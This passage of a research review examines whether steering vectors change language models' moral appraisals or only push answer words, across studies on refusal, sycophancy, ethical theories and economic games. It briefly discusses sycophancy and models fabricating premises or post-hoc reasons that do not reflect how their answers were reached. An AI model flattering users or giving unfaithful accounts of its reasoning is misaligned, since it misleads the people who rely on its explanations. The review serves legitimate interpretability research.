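Zhao and colleagues infer from the cake example that the refusal direction leaves the model's judgment of harm unchanged. But a model that only became more inclined to say "No" would also answer "No" about the cake, so the bomb example is more informative. Adding the refusal direction makes the model deny that a request for a bomb could cause harm, which a push towards words of refusal would explain but a harsher appraisal would not.

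In a discussion under an online summary, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, one of the researchers agreed that the direction may work by "directly eliciting refusal tokens". The researcher expected that, without the instruction to answer "Certainly" or "No", the steered model would sometimes decline to answer and sometimes still give something like a "No".

Steering along the harmfulness direction has the effects expected of a change in appraisal. The model refuses when the user asks for a cake recipe, and answers "Certainly" when asked whether the request could cause harm. A fixed push toward particular words could produce both results only if it raised "Sorry" in one format and "Certainly" in the other, which would be odd. Asking "Is this request safe?" with the same two answers would test for such a push, since a model that rates the request as more harmful should then say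 "No".

This is good evidence that steering can change an evaluation, though not quite a moral one. Like a moral appraisal, the evaluation depends on the case and guides more than one kind of output. But it is about consequences, specifically whether something could cause harm. Surgery can cause harm and still be right, and breaking a promise can be wrong even if nobody suffers. The model is also judging requests made to it, after being trained on which ones to refuse, whereas in NormBank or ETHICS it judges what other people do. Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction may vary across risk categories, while the refusal direction is more consistent. We would expect the opposite if the models used one general appraisal of badness.

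The experiment also bears on where to read and add a vector. The harmfulness direction comes from the end of the instruction, much like the scenario-end vectors that had almost no effect on NormBank. But Zhao and colleagues steer the hidden states of the instruction, whereas Gao and colleagues mostly added their vectors just before the answer. This difference may explain why the results differ. The emphasis on harm in safety training may also contribute.

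### Opposite statements and unrelated questions

Testing only one side of a question can be misleading. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) used pairs of opposite stances to test a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. On opinion questions where both sides are equally defensible, agreement fell by 92% for one stance and 75% for the other, as it should in a less sycophantic model. But agreement with plain facts, such as that the Earth is round, also fell, by 20%.

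Agreement with the matching false statements was already too low to fall further. An experimenter who tested only those statements would have concluded that the vector didn't affect the model's answers about facts. Tests of moral steering have the same weakness when they include only acts that the model already condemns.

Asking unrelated questions is a weaker check for a general push towards "yes" than reversing the question. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), the experimenters added vectors for various concepts to Claude Opus 4.1 to see whether it would notice them. To rule out such a push, they also added the vectors while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and it did not answer "yes" more often.

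*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated this check on a Qwen and a Llama model. Steering again left nearly all the answers to unrelated questions unchanged. The largest exception was that Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7% of the time. But on absurd questions closer to the subject of the experiment, "yes" became far more frequent. Steering with a moral vector could likewise leave answers about snakes or capital cities unchanged but make "yes" more likely whenever the question is about conduct. Reversing the moral question itself would detect this.

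### Do all the ratings rise together?

On the Norwegian MFQ-30, each of the five foundation scores is the sum of six ratings, so a push towards high digits or agreement would raise every score, as it would on the MFQ-2.

Andersen and Dichas built each vector from one pair of contrasting Norwegian sentences, using the average hidden state of each sentence at layer 15, and added it at every token of the questionnaire prompt with α = 5. Gemma 4 gave these scores, on a scale from 6 to 36:

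| Steering | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 24.2 | 22.1 | 24.7 |
| Towards loyalty | 27.0 | 26.9 | 29.9 | 30.4 | 30.6 |
| Towards betrayal | 29.9 | 29.7 | 25.2 | 25.4 | 26.3 |
| Towards care and fairness | 28.6 | 32.9 | 30.7 | 30.5 | 31.6 |
| Towards loyalty, authority and purity | 17.1 | 22.9 | 22.1 | 21.5 | 23.2 |

Steering towards loyalty lowered the care and fairness ratings by almost 8 points each and raised the other three, and the average of the five increased by less than 1 point. A simple push towards high digits can't explain this.

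A changed appraisal doesn't explain it well either. Steering towards betrayal, which uses the same vector with its sign reversed, also lowered care and fairness and raised the other three. The vector meant to strengthen care and fairness lowered both. All three interventions moved the scores closer together, from a spread of 12.6 points to less than 5. The most likely explanation is that steering made the model less responsive to the content of the items. Andersen and Dichas chose the steering strength using another model, NorMistral-7B, where stronger steering reduced the answers to a single digit.

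Flattening may not fully explain the loyalty result. It can bring scores together but shouldn't reverse their order, and steering towards loyalty moved the three group-centred foundations from 11 points below care and fairness to about 3 points above them. Steering towards betrayal did not reverse the order. The reversal could be a small effect of the intended kind, but it comes from a single pair of sentences in one model, without a random vector for comparison.

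The fourth vector lowered all five scores, but care fell by 17.6 points and authority by only 0.6. In Qwen3-14B, one vector towards care and fairness and another towards the other three foundations lowered the scores to about 9 and 7, close to the minimum of 6. Both vectors made the model answer "1" to almost everything despite their opposite aims, so they seem to have either shifted its choice of digit directly or impaired the model generally.

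The equivalent of a reversed question is a reversed scale, on which 1 means "extremely relevant" and 6 means "not relevant". Andersen and Dichas convert each rating d on this scale to 7 − d. Suppose steering raises a rating by 0.9 on the ordinary scale and lowers the converted rating by 0.3 on the reversed one. The average of the two changes, 0.3, is the effect on the content, and half the difference between them, 0.6, is the push towards high digits.

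They used the reversed scale with unsteered models and with personas described in the prompt, but not with steering vectors. Without steering, Qwen3-8B passed the questionnaire's attention check with a probability of 99% on the ordinary scale but only 30% on the reversed one, so it seems to respond to the digits more than to their meaning. Answers from such a model can't show whether steering changed its appraisal. Gemma 4 and Qwen3-14B passed on both scales and would be better subjects, if the steering is weak enough that they can still tell the items apart.

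## Free-text answers and the reasons they give

Free-text answers give reasons for a verdict, which ratings, letters and one-word answers leave out. Reasons that fit the steered verdict are only weak evidence that steering changed the model's appraisal, because a model that has already written "wrong" is likely to argue against the act even if its appraisal has not changed.

### Reasons that follow a verdict

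Models can give reasons for a choice they made without any. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers showed models ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly. The models had not chosen at that point, because every run had the same transcript, and therefore the same internal state, yet their later answers were spread across the ten options. Once a model named an option, it kept to it in about 99% of continuations, and its explanations fit that option. When the researchers put both a secret choice and a reason for it into the context beforehand, the models gave that reason.

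However, a model given a fixed verdict doesn't always write reasons that support it. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) reports a fact-checking test with LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which can fill in the parts of a text in any order. The experimenters inserted a false verdict and let the model write the justification around it. In 44% of cases, the justification contradicted the verdict and supported the correct answer. Justifications would probably contradict an inserted moral verdict less often, because there are reasons for and against most everyday acts.

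The tendency to fit reasons to an answer also varies between models. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) compares the explanations that models write when grading other texts, with and without seeing a label. The label affected the wording even when it didn't change the verdict. The share of wording that conformed to the label was about 0.43 for Mistral-7B and 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama-3.1-8B, but no more than about 0.10 for Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Gao and colleagues used models from all four families on NormBank, so a study of the reasons models give under steering would need a separate baseline for each.

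*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) found that models gave more duty-based reasons when they reasoned before deciding, and more reasons about consequences when they decided first. So even if steering only made a model state its verdict earlier, a classifier of ethical schools, such as the one Tlaie used, could assign its answers to a different school.

### Reasons that come first

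A model's answer may already be fixed before it writes either its reasons or its verdict, so asking for the reasons first is of limited help. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) studied this in five Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. One of its four tasks is to judge whether a social interaction is acceptable, using items from Social Chemistry.

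They took the hidden states at the last token before the reasoning began and built a vector by contrasting questions the model later answered "yes" with those it answered "no". On the acceptability task, this vector predicted the final answer almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.993 to 0.998 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The written reasoning changed accuracy on that task by only −1.4 to +2.6 percentage points.

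Cox and colleagues then added this direction at every token the model generated. It flipped more answers than random directions of the same length, although strong random steering also flipped many. Where steering had led to a wrong answer, GPT-5-mini checked whether the stated premises were true and whether the answer followed from them. In some cases the model stated true premises but drew a conclusion they didn't support, which is how an answer-token effect would look in free text. In others it invented a premise. In one sports question, the steered model wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and then gave the answer this would support.

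Invented premises are harder to interpret. The vector may have directly changed what the model wrote about Messi, or it may have committed the model to an answer that it then justified. Moral cases are harder still, because a model can reach a harsher verdict without a false premise. It can describe the box of pens accurately but give more weight to the employer's loss. Checking facts and logic therefore won't show whether the model's appraisal changed or it rationalised its answer.

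### Steering the verdict and the reasons separately

A better check controls the verdict and the steering independently. Suppose the model states its verdict on the pens before its reasons, and a judge rates how harsh the reasons are from 0 to 10. The scores below are invented.

| Verdict in the text | Steering during the reasons | Score if reasons only follow the verdict | Score if the appraisal has changed |
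|---|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable", the model's own | Off | 3 | 3 |
| "Wrong", inserted by the experimenter | Off | 7 | 7 |
| "Wrong", produced by steering | On | 7 | 9 |
| "Acceptable", inserted by the experimenter | On | 3 | 5 |

Both accounts predict a rise of at least 4 points from no steering to ordinary steering, so comparing only those two conditions cannot distinguish them. Inserting "wrong" into an unsteered model's answer shows how much of that rise the word alone can produce. The last row is the most informative because the reasons have to become harsher while the text says that the act is acceptable. Even then, the judge should score the considerations a model raises and not its vocabulary, because otherwise a vector that favours harsh words would pass.

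An experimenter could also steer until the verdict appears and then stop. This differs slightly from inserting the word, because the stored results of the steered computation can still influence the reasons, as they influenced the choice between zones in Berg and Kaiser's experiment. If the reasons are harsher after steering has stopped than after an inserted "wrong", the difference must come from the stored results.

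An inserted verdict should also look like the model's own. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), a model was biased towards an earlier answer shown in the prompt, but not when the prompt attributed that answer to a different model.

Cox and colleagues steered the model throughout its answer, so their results can't distinguish a changed appraisal from changed answer words. Xu and Sun's main experiments have the same limitation, but one of their further tests changes the model only before it starts to write.

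### The competing-target test

Xu and Sun ask whether a vector named after an ethical theory makes a model reason by that theory. They compare Kantian deontology, which judges an act by the rule it follows, with act utilitarianism, which judges it by the welfare it produces. The two theories often differ only in their reasons. A Kantian and a utilitarian may both advise against deceiving a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would reduce overall welfare.

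The models are Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3.5-9B, all instruction-tuned. To build a vector, Xu and Sun give a model the same dilemma twice, once with a neutral request for a decision and reasons, and once asking it to apply a defined theory. They take the difference between the hidden states at the end of the two prompts, then combine these differences over many dilemmas, using three methods.

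A language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores every answer for both theories. It awards up to two points each for using the theory's standard, applying it to the situation and supporting the conclusion with it. Dividing the total by six gives a score Y between 0 and 1. Xu and Sun then compare each vector with the one built in the same way for the rival theory:

Spec(K) = Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)

Spec(U) = Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)

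Here Y_K(v_U) is the Kantian score of an answer steered with the utilitarian vector, and the other terms follow the same pattern. The reported specificity is the average of the two.

Suppose the Kantian vector raises the Kantian score by 0.20 and the utilitarian score by 0.15, while the utilitarian vector raises the same scores by 0.18 and 0.17. Each vector raises its target score and would easily beat a random vector that changed nothing. But both specificities are only 0.02, because the rival vector raises each target score almost as much.

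Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point scale. They count a vector pair as below this margin only if the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is below 1/12 and a further significance test supports this. They can then conclude that a useful difference is absent, which they could not conclude from a non-significant result alone.

### Two theories, nearly the same answers

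The first test used eight dilemmas that had played no part in building or tuning the vectors. With three methods and two positive strengths, each model had six configurations, and all 18 came out below the margin. Xu and Sun then repeated one configuration, the plain average at strength 3, on 24 further dilemmas. The results for all 32 are:

| Model | Effect of naming the theory in the prompt | Specificity of the vectors | Upper bound (margin 0.083) | Pairs with identical answers |
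|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 | 0.021 | 0.035 | 5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.90 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.012 | 33% |

(The effect of the prompt uses the same formula, with the two instructions in place of the two vectors.)

The models can reason by either theory when asked, since an instruction raises one score and lowers the other. The vectors instead moved both scores alike. Sometimes the Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word, so no judge could score the two differently. At strength 1.5 on the first eight dilemmas, about a fifth of the pairs in Llama and OLMo were identical. Nearly all of these answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had changed the text in the same way. In Qwen, most of the identical answers matched the unsteered answer.

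Weak steering explains part of this result, because two vectors that barely do anything will always look interchangeable. The strongest vectors in the main experiment were only a sixth to a half as long as the average differences they came from, and none met Xu and Sun's standard of usefulness on the new dilemmas. When Xu and Sun used the average differences at full length, the specificity was still only 0.02 to 0.03, but in OLMo and Qwen the interval was too wide to exclude 1/12. At double length it was 0.06 in Llama, 0.05 in Qwen and 0.14 in OLMo. Both of OLMo's vectors lowered the utilitarian score, the Kantian one by more, so the 0.14 doesn't mean that they moved the score in opposite directions. At least one of them also damaged the coherence or accuracy of the text beyond the limit Xu and Sun set.

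### What the two vectors have in common

Any two vectors can be written as a shared part s plus or minus a part d that separates them:

v_K = s + d

v_U = s − d

If two vectors are equally long and have cosine similarity c, the part that separates them accounts for (1 − c)/2 of each vector's squared length. The average similarity was 0.85 to 0.90, depending on the model, so only 5 to 8% of the squared length distinguishes Kant from utilitarianism.

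The rest seems to be a request to apply an unspecified framework. The shared part is more similar to the change produced by an instruction to apply an unnamed ethical framework than to the change produced by a non-moral paragraph of similar length. Vectors for virtue ethics and two contract theories also contain it. The shared part of an economic and a legal perspective has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with it, so it isn't specific to ethics. Adding it alone shifted answers towards Kantian reasoning in every model, but the effect was clearly larger than that of a random direction only in OLMo.

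Steering along d alone does better at a high enough dose. At its natural length, d recovered about a tenth of the separation that a prompt achieves, no more than a random vector as long as the full framework vectors. At higher doses it recovered between a quarter and four tenths within the quality limits, while a random direction of similar length recovered at most an eighth. Steering can therefore target something specific to each theory, but the ordinary way of building a vector obscures it.

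Xu and Sun also tried changing the model's hidden states only before it began to answer. At the last token of a neutral prompt, they replaced the state at every layer with the state from a prompt that defined the theory. The model then assigned the same probabilities to its first word as it did with the theory prompt, but the answers that followed recovered at most 2% of that prompt's effect. So with long answers, matching a model's state when it starts to write doesn't ensure that its reasons will match. This is only a partial version of the check with inserted verdicts, because the change ended before the model had written a verdict.

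A control with optimistic and pessimistic tones shows that steering vectors can pass the test. Those two vectors were much less alike, with cosine similarities of 0.2 to 0.5. At double length, their specificity was 0.22 to 0.28, well above the margin in all three models, and each moved the text towards its own tone. Tone may be easier to steer towards than a theory, because a few cheerful or gloomy words can establish it, whereas the theory scores require an argument.

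The theory scores also have weaknesses. When Claude Opus 4.6 rescored a subset, it put the vectors in the same classes, but its Kantian scores correlated with the first judge's at only 0.22 to 0.34. One published example suggests why. In it, a teacher who suspects a pupil of cheating can either follow school policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer mentions honesty, fairness and possible harm to an innocent student, and the judge gives it 0.83 for both theories. Scores that high for ordinary moral prose leave little room for a vector to raise either one.

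All four published answers to this dilemma, with and without steering or an instruction, choose to talk to the pupil. The experiment measures reasons, not verdicts, so it can't show whether steering changes what a model would recommend when the theories conflict. The same design could test verdict vectors, such as one for "morally wrong" and another for "unwise". An experimenter could check whether steering with the first produces objections about harm to other people and steering with the second produces objections about drawbacks for the person acting. If both produced the same objections, the reasons would reflect a general negative evaluation.

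### Calibrated control of a theory's name

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) report much finer control over the same two theories. A user can ask for a mix such as 80% utilitarian and 20% deontological reasoning, and the method adjusts the model to match. They tested it on 495 summarised dilemmas from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", using Llama-2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

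The method begins by finding layers where the same attention heads carry information about both theories but different feed-forward units respond to each. Blocking the signal from those heads to one theory's units pushes the model towards the other theory. Yuan and colleagues record hidden states under both kinds of blocking and extract two directions, e_U for utilitarianism and e_D for deontology. While the model writes, they make the smallest change Δh to the hidden state h that satisfies

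k (e_D − e_U)·(h + Δh) = log(a_D / a_U)

where a_U and a_D are the requested weights and k is a scaling constant. For an 80/20 request, the right-hand side is log(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the change depends on the current hidden state, so a model that already leans the right way receives a smaller push.

The equation fixes a quantity inside the model, and whether the output matches is a separate question. To measure that, the prompt asks for a verdict followed by one sentence of reasoning that begins "From a", then the name of a theory, then "perspective". After "From a", Yuan and colleagues compute

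U = p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)]

using the first token of each name. These are the averages of U, in percent:

| Requested utilitarian weight | Llama-2 | Vicuna | Yi-1.5 | Llama-2, choosing A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 100 | 86 | 100 |
| 80% | 83 | 94 | 78 | 87 |
| 60% | 62 | 57 | 72 | 60 |
| 40% | 41 | 42 | 42 | 35 |
| 20% | 17 | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| 0% | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |

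Across all eleven settings from 0 to 100%, the average error was 2.2 percentage points for Llama-2, 4.7 for Vicuna and 8.6 for Yi-1.5. Vicuna needed an extra step that first pushed it towards the favoured theory. Merely stating the weights in the prompt worked far worse, with Llama-2 missing by up to 30 points.

This is impressive control over which name the model writes, but much weaker evidence about how the model reasons. Yuan and colleagues chose the feed-forward units by how closely their input weights align with the output vectors for "deontology" and "utilitarianism". They then measured the probability of those same words and counted the names in the finished answers. Neither measure includes the verdict, which the model writes before the name.

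Human raters read 100 answers each from Llama-2 and Vicuna and judged that the justification matched the named theory in 81% of Llama-2's answers and 85% of Vicuna's. This is some evidence about the reasons, but the name comes before the justification. A model that has written "From a utilitarian perspective" is likely to go on to discuss consequences, regardless of why it wrote "utilitarian". Inserting the names into unsteered answers would show how much of the match comes from the name itself.

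The test in the last column of the table is better evidence that the method controls more than a name. Its prompt asks whether the general priority should be never to violate rights or duties (option A) or to maximise overall welfare (option B). The choices tracked the requested weights fairly well, although neither theory's name appeared. But option A always stood for duty, and all 495 runs used the same abstract question, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would treat a particular dilemma.

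Differences in scoring and steering could explain why the two studies appear to disagree. In Yuan and colleagues' measure, any gain for one theory is an equal loss for the other, so the measure can't detect an answer that applies both more strongly. Xu and Sun score the two theories separately and give no credit for merely naming one. Yuan and colleagues also edit many layers with changes that depend on the hidden state, whereas Xu and Sun mostly add a fixed vector at one layer. Scoring the answers from *Where Paths Split* with Xu and Sun's rubric would show whether the reasons in those answers are calibrated as well as the theory names.

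### When multiple choice and open answers disagree

Free-text answers can also show that a vector that works on lettered options has little effect elsewhere. Gao and colleagues tested this with the published Llama 2 vectors for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy. They measured how much each vector changed the usual margin on multiple-choice questions, and also had the models answer open questions. Three language models scored each of the 918 open answers from 0 to 10 for the behaviour, and the researchers used the median score.

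| Behaviour | Model | Multiple choice (change in margin) | Open answers (change in score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 13B | +3.81 | +2.72 |
| Hallucination | 7B | +2.82 | +0.29 |
| Refusal | 13B | +3.76 | +0.10 |
| Refusal | 7B | +2.80 | −0.36 |
| Sycophancy | 13B | −0.66 | +0.49 |
| Sycophancy | 7B | −0.29 | +1.74 |

(The columns use different scales and steering strengths, so only the direction of the effects is comparable.)

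Refusal rose only in multiple choice, and sycophancy only in open text. Hallucination rose on average in both formats, but the open-text increase comes almost entirely from the larger model. The 7B model's interval for that increase runs from −0.65 to 1.24. The sycophancy result depends mainly on the 7B model.

The refusal vector kept almost all of its multiple-choice effect when A and B were swapped, a test that the NormBank vectors failed, but it still didn't make the models refuse more in their own words. Knowing that a vector's effect follows the meaning of the options rather than their letters is evidently not enough to predict what a model will write. However, the choice of questions may partly explain this result. According to one judge, GPT-5.1, the average change in refusal was 0.00 with an interval from 0.00 to 0.00, which suggests that hardly any answer's score changed. That would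 happen if the models already complied with nearly all of the requests, or refused nearly all of them, and steering was too weak to alter this.

The scoring looks sound. On 180 answers, the judges' scores correlated at 0.93 with those of human raters who did not know which answers came from a steered model.

Refusal concerns what the model will do for a user, hallucination concerns facts, and sycophancy concerns agreement with the user. None of these behaviours is a moral verdict, so the results show only that the two formats can disagree. A smaller result from ethics is consistent with this. In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained classifiers on hidden states to predict the correct answers to ETHICS questions, then steered the model along the directions they found. Steering changed whether the model preferred option A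 or option B, but it did not make the model's ethical judgments more accurate.

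## Choices made without evaluative words

An experimenter can also ask a model what to do instead of whether something is right or wrong. If the prompt and answers contain no evaluative words, and each action appears equally often under each option letter, a change in the model's choices can't come from steering that just makes words such as "wrong" or a particular letter more likely.

A choice also depends on how the options compare. If steering makes a model judge both taking the office pens and leaving them as more acceptable by the same amount, its verdict on taking them may change while its choice stays the same. The stance direction of Liga and colleagues raised the scores of both the better and the worse version of a phrase, so it might have little effect on a choice between the two.

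### Choosing between two versions of a phrase

Liga and colleagues tested such choices in their 14 models without steering them. The prompt lists the two versions of a pair, for example comforting and mocking a crying child, as Option A and Option B, and ends with "I choose Option". Each pair appears in both orders, and the gap is

gap = [z(A) − z(B)], better version as A, minus [z(A) − z(B)], better version as B

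where z is a letter's logit. A preference for one letter adds the same amount to both terms and cancels. If a model favours "A" by 2 logits and the better version by 1, the terms are 3 and 1, and the gap is 2.

The models chose the better version in a median of 90% of the pairs, so their preferences between acts don't depend on evaluative words in the prompt or the answer. Liga and colleagues then removed the ten attention heads they had located in each model using moral completions. For comparison, they removed 20 random sets of ten heads.

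| Prompt | Gap removed on moral pairs | Gap removed by random heads | Models where the located heads beat every random set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The phrase followed by "is" | 24% | 3% | 13 of 14 |
| "I choose Option" | 24% | 5% | 6 of 14 |
| Which option contains a given word? | 7% | 5% | 3 of 14 |

(The percentages are medians over the models.)

The last row is a control that requires a choice between the same options but no evaluation. In Gemma-2B and Qwen2.5-3B, two of the six models in the middle row, removing the located heads eliminated the whole gap in the control as well. Those two models seem to have lost the ability to pick between listed options at all. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the heads eliminated 44% of the gap in the choice and 15% of the gap in the control. In two instruction-tuned models, the gap in the choice grew after the removal. The heads that shape verdicts therefore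 also seem to guide choices in some models, but not all.

Removing a model's components shows what a choice depends on, but it doesn't show how a steering vector would affect that choice. Weakening a preference is also easier than creating or reversing one, because almost any serious damage to a model will weaken its preferences.

### Breaking a rule or keeping it

Sauter and Schirmer steered choices between actions. In one of their dilemmas, a gang has taken hostages, and the options are "I refuse to kill the leader" and "I kill the leader". They built each steering vector from 106 original dilemmas paired with their more tempting variations, and all the prompts used to build the vectors labeled the actions A and B.

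The scoring was more varied than the construction. The model answered three questions about each scenario: one asked it to name a letter, one to compare the two actions, and one to repeat the action it preferred. It answered each question ten times with the actions in each order, which gives 60 answers per scenario. The score is the share of answers in which the model chose to break the rule. On 32 new scenarios, the fitted effect of the added detail about consequences ranged from about −2 percentage points at strength −5 to 20 points at strength 5.

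A push towards one letter doesn't explain this. When each action has each letter half of the time, pushing towards "A" or "B" has roughly the same average effect, so strengths of 5 and −5 should have given similar results. Steering every token also worked much better than steering only the last token of the prompt. If the vector acted directly on the first answer token, adding it at earlier tokens would help little, so some of the effect probably comes from how the model processes the dilemma.

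The effect may still not be a moral one. In the hostage case, breaking the rule means acting and keeping it means refusing to act, so a vector that made the model more likely to act, whatever the action, would give the same result. This is a real possibility, because Cheung and colleagues found that chatbots strongly favour doing nothing. Dilemmas in which doing nothing breaks the rule, such as failing to keep a promise, would help to distinguish a moral effect from a general tendency to act.

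### Returning money sent by mistake

*Echoes of Deeds* provides the best evidence so far that steering can change moral choices without acting through evaluative words. Eight models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, each play a person who faces a choice. For example, a utility company has credited Alex €30 by mistake, and Alex can return all, half or none of it. The prompt also mentions something unrelated that Alex did last week.

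The researchers built a vector by subtracting hidden states on prompts with a neutral past event from those on prompts with a good deed. They added it at every token of prompts with a neutral event. Each decision appeared three times so that each action was labeled with each letter once. When the vector was about a tenth as long as a typical hidden state, adding it raised the probability of the most moral action by up to 17.1 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that probability by up to 16.4. In all eight models, adding the vector raised the log odds of that action and subtracting it lowered them. In Qwen2.5-7B, the odds changed more than elevenfold but the average probability changed by less than 3 points, presumably because the model was already almost certain in most cases.

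The researchers also checked whether steering had made a model answer with one letter regardless of the options. The letters assigned to the actions rotated, so a model that consistently chose the same action would spread its answers over all three letters. Only Llama-3.2-3B failed this check, under negative steering at the strength chosen for that model.

The moral vector also had a larger effect than the control vector for favourable but non-moral events in 14 of 16 comparisons, by up to 23.4 points. That gap exceeds the moral vector's own largest effect, so this control vector must have had the opposite effect in at least one model. The two vectors' effects differ more than the similar directions in Liga and colleagues' models would suggest.

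The comparison is somewhat biased towards the moral vector. The researchers chose the layer and token for each model partly because the moral vector beat the favourable one there on separate validation cases, and they did not look for the layer where the favourable vector worked best. The control also covers only pleasantness, not general approval of conduct, so a vector built from tactful or prudent behaviour might have done as well as the moral one.

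Another explanation is that steering changes the character the model is playing. A vector built from descriptions of a decent person could make the model portray Alex as more decent without changing how it evaluates keeping the money. When the prompt attributed the good deed to somebody else, its effect on the choice shrank in four of the eight models, which suggests that the character matters. The moral option also always requires Alex to give up something, such as money, time or effort, so the vector could represent self-sacrifice.

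A test on cases from *Moral Stories* included other kinds of choice, such as whether to study for an exam or cheat. Steering with both signs moved the probabilities as intended in five of the eight models. But the prompts include the relevant norm, for example "It's bad to cheat on a school exam", so the test doesn't rule out that steering worked through evaluative words.

### How much money to give

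Asking for an amount of money avoids option letters. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in economic games. They built a steering vector from sparse autoencoder features that differed between generous and selfish personas in the Dictator Game, where a player divides 100 units with a stranger. They then used the vector in other games with no persona in the prompt. In the Trust Game, a player decides how much to invest with another player, who may or may not return some of it. Adding the vector raised the average investment from 16.4% to 43.2% of the available money, and subtracting it lowered the average to 2.8%.

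A preference for larger numbers could explain much of this. Adding the vector raised gifts, contributions and investments, but it also raised the smallest offer the model would accept from another player. A higher minimum is more demanding rather than kinder, though it could still reflect a concern for fairness. Some of the features also promote words such as "zero", "minimal", "split" and "equal".

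Zhang and colleagues tested whether the vector shifts numbers in general by applying it to three numerical puzzles, and found almost no change. But each puzzle has one correct answer, so a moderate push could leave the answer unchanged, as it did with "Paris". A better check would be to ask the model how much it would *keep*, since greater generosity should then lower the number.

### Policy answers and party rankings

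In *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues tested steering on the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voter-advice questionnaire. Users give their opinions on policy statements, and the tool calculates how closely they agree with each party (*Large Means Left*, 2025). The questionnaire doesn't require moral verdicts, but a vector that favours agreement could still affect the answers.

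In Mistral-7B, vectors for positive emotions moved answers to the left and vectors for negative emotions moved them to the right, but the ranking of the parties stayed the same in all 84 steered conditions. A ranking can stay the same even when answers change. For example, if a model agrees with one party on 28 of 40 statements and with another on 22, and two answers switch from the first party's position to the second's, the first party still leads by 26 to 24.

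The other two models' answers hardly changed. Qwen2.5-7B gave locked answers on 89% of the statements and Gemma-2-9B on 95%. As with Shi's conflict pairs, the margin could have shifted a lot without changing the answers.

Hollbeck and colleagues also built a vector from the contrast between deontology and consequentialism. In Mistral-7B, it shifted answers on a test of moral reasoning in the predicted direction, but the effect did not carry over to the Wahl-O-Mat or a second political test. In Gemma-2-9B, it had no effect even on the moral test. The Mistral result is weak evidence against a changed appraisal, since a Kantian and a utilitarian can agree on many policies. But it does show that a vector can shift answers on a moral-reasoning test without affecting answers to practical questions.

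### Steering a verdict and then an action

Few steering studies measure both a moral verdict and a later action in the same model. Sauter and Schirmer came close, because they also ran their steered model on ETHICS. On its commonsense questions, accuracy was 58.6% with the vector for emotional details at strength −5, 70.8% without steering, and 72.0% with the vector at strength 5. But accuracy doesn't distinguish wrongly excusing an act from wrongly condemning one, so these figures don't show whether the model's verdicts became more lenient as it became more willing to break rules. Accuracy stayed at 49.7% on the deontology questions and 50.1% on the justice questions for all three vectors at every strength, which suggests that the model gave nearly every question the same answer.

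The closest match is an experiment on generosity and forgiveness in *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026), which steered Qwen2.5-7B and asked it for a decision and a short justification. GPT-4.1-mini rated how strongly each response expressed the trait and separately extracted the decision. With moderate steering towards altruism, both the ratings and the decisions changed as intended, and the average gift in the Dictator Game rose from $15 to as much as $55.

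Words and actions did not always change together. In a game where the model had cost another player $100, the strongest steering tripled the altruism rating but raised the model's offer of compensation by only half. Steering towards forgiveness raised the forgiveness ratings in every game, yet in several games the model's decisions became less forgiving. In a Trust Game with a player who had betrayed it, the steered model wrote about rebuilding confidence and sent only around $30, as a cautious first step.

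An experimenter who read only the justifications would have concluded that steering made the model more forgiving. The vector may mostly have promoted the language of forgiveness, or it may have led the model to regard a cautious second chance as the forgiving thing to do. The ratings can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they measure how forgiving a response sounds, not how the model judges an act. The justification and the decision also appear in the same response, so one can influence the other. Asking for a verdict and an action in separate conversations would prevent the model from choosing an action to match a verdict it had already given.
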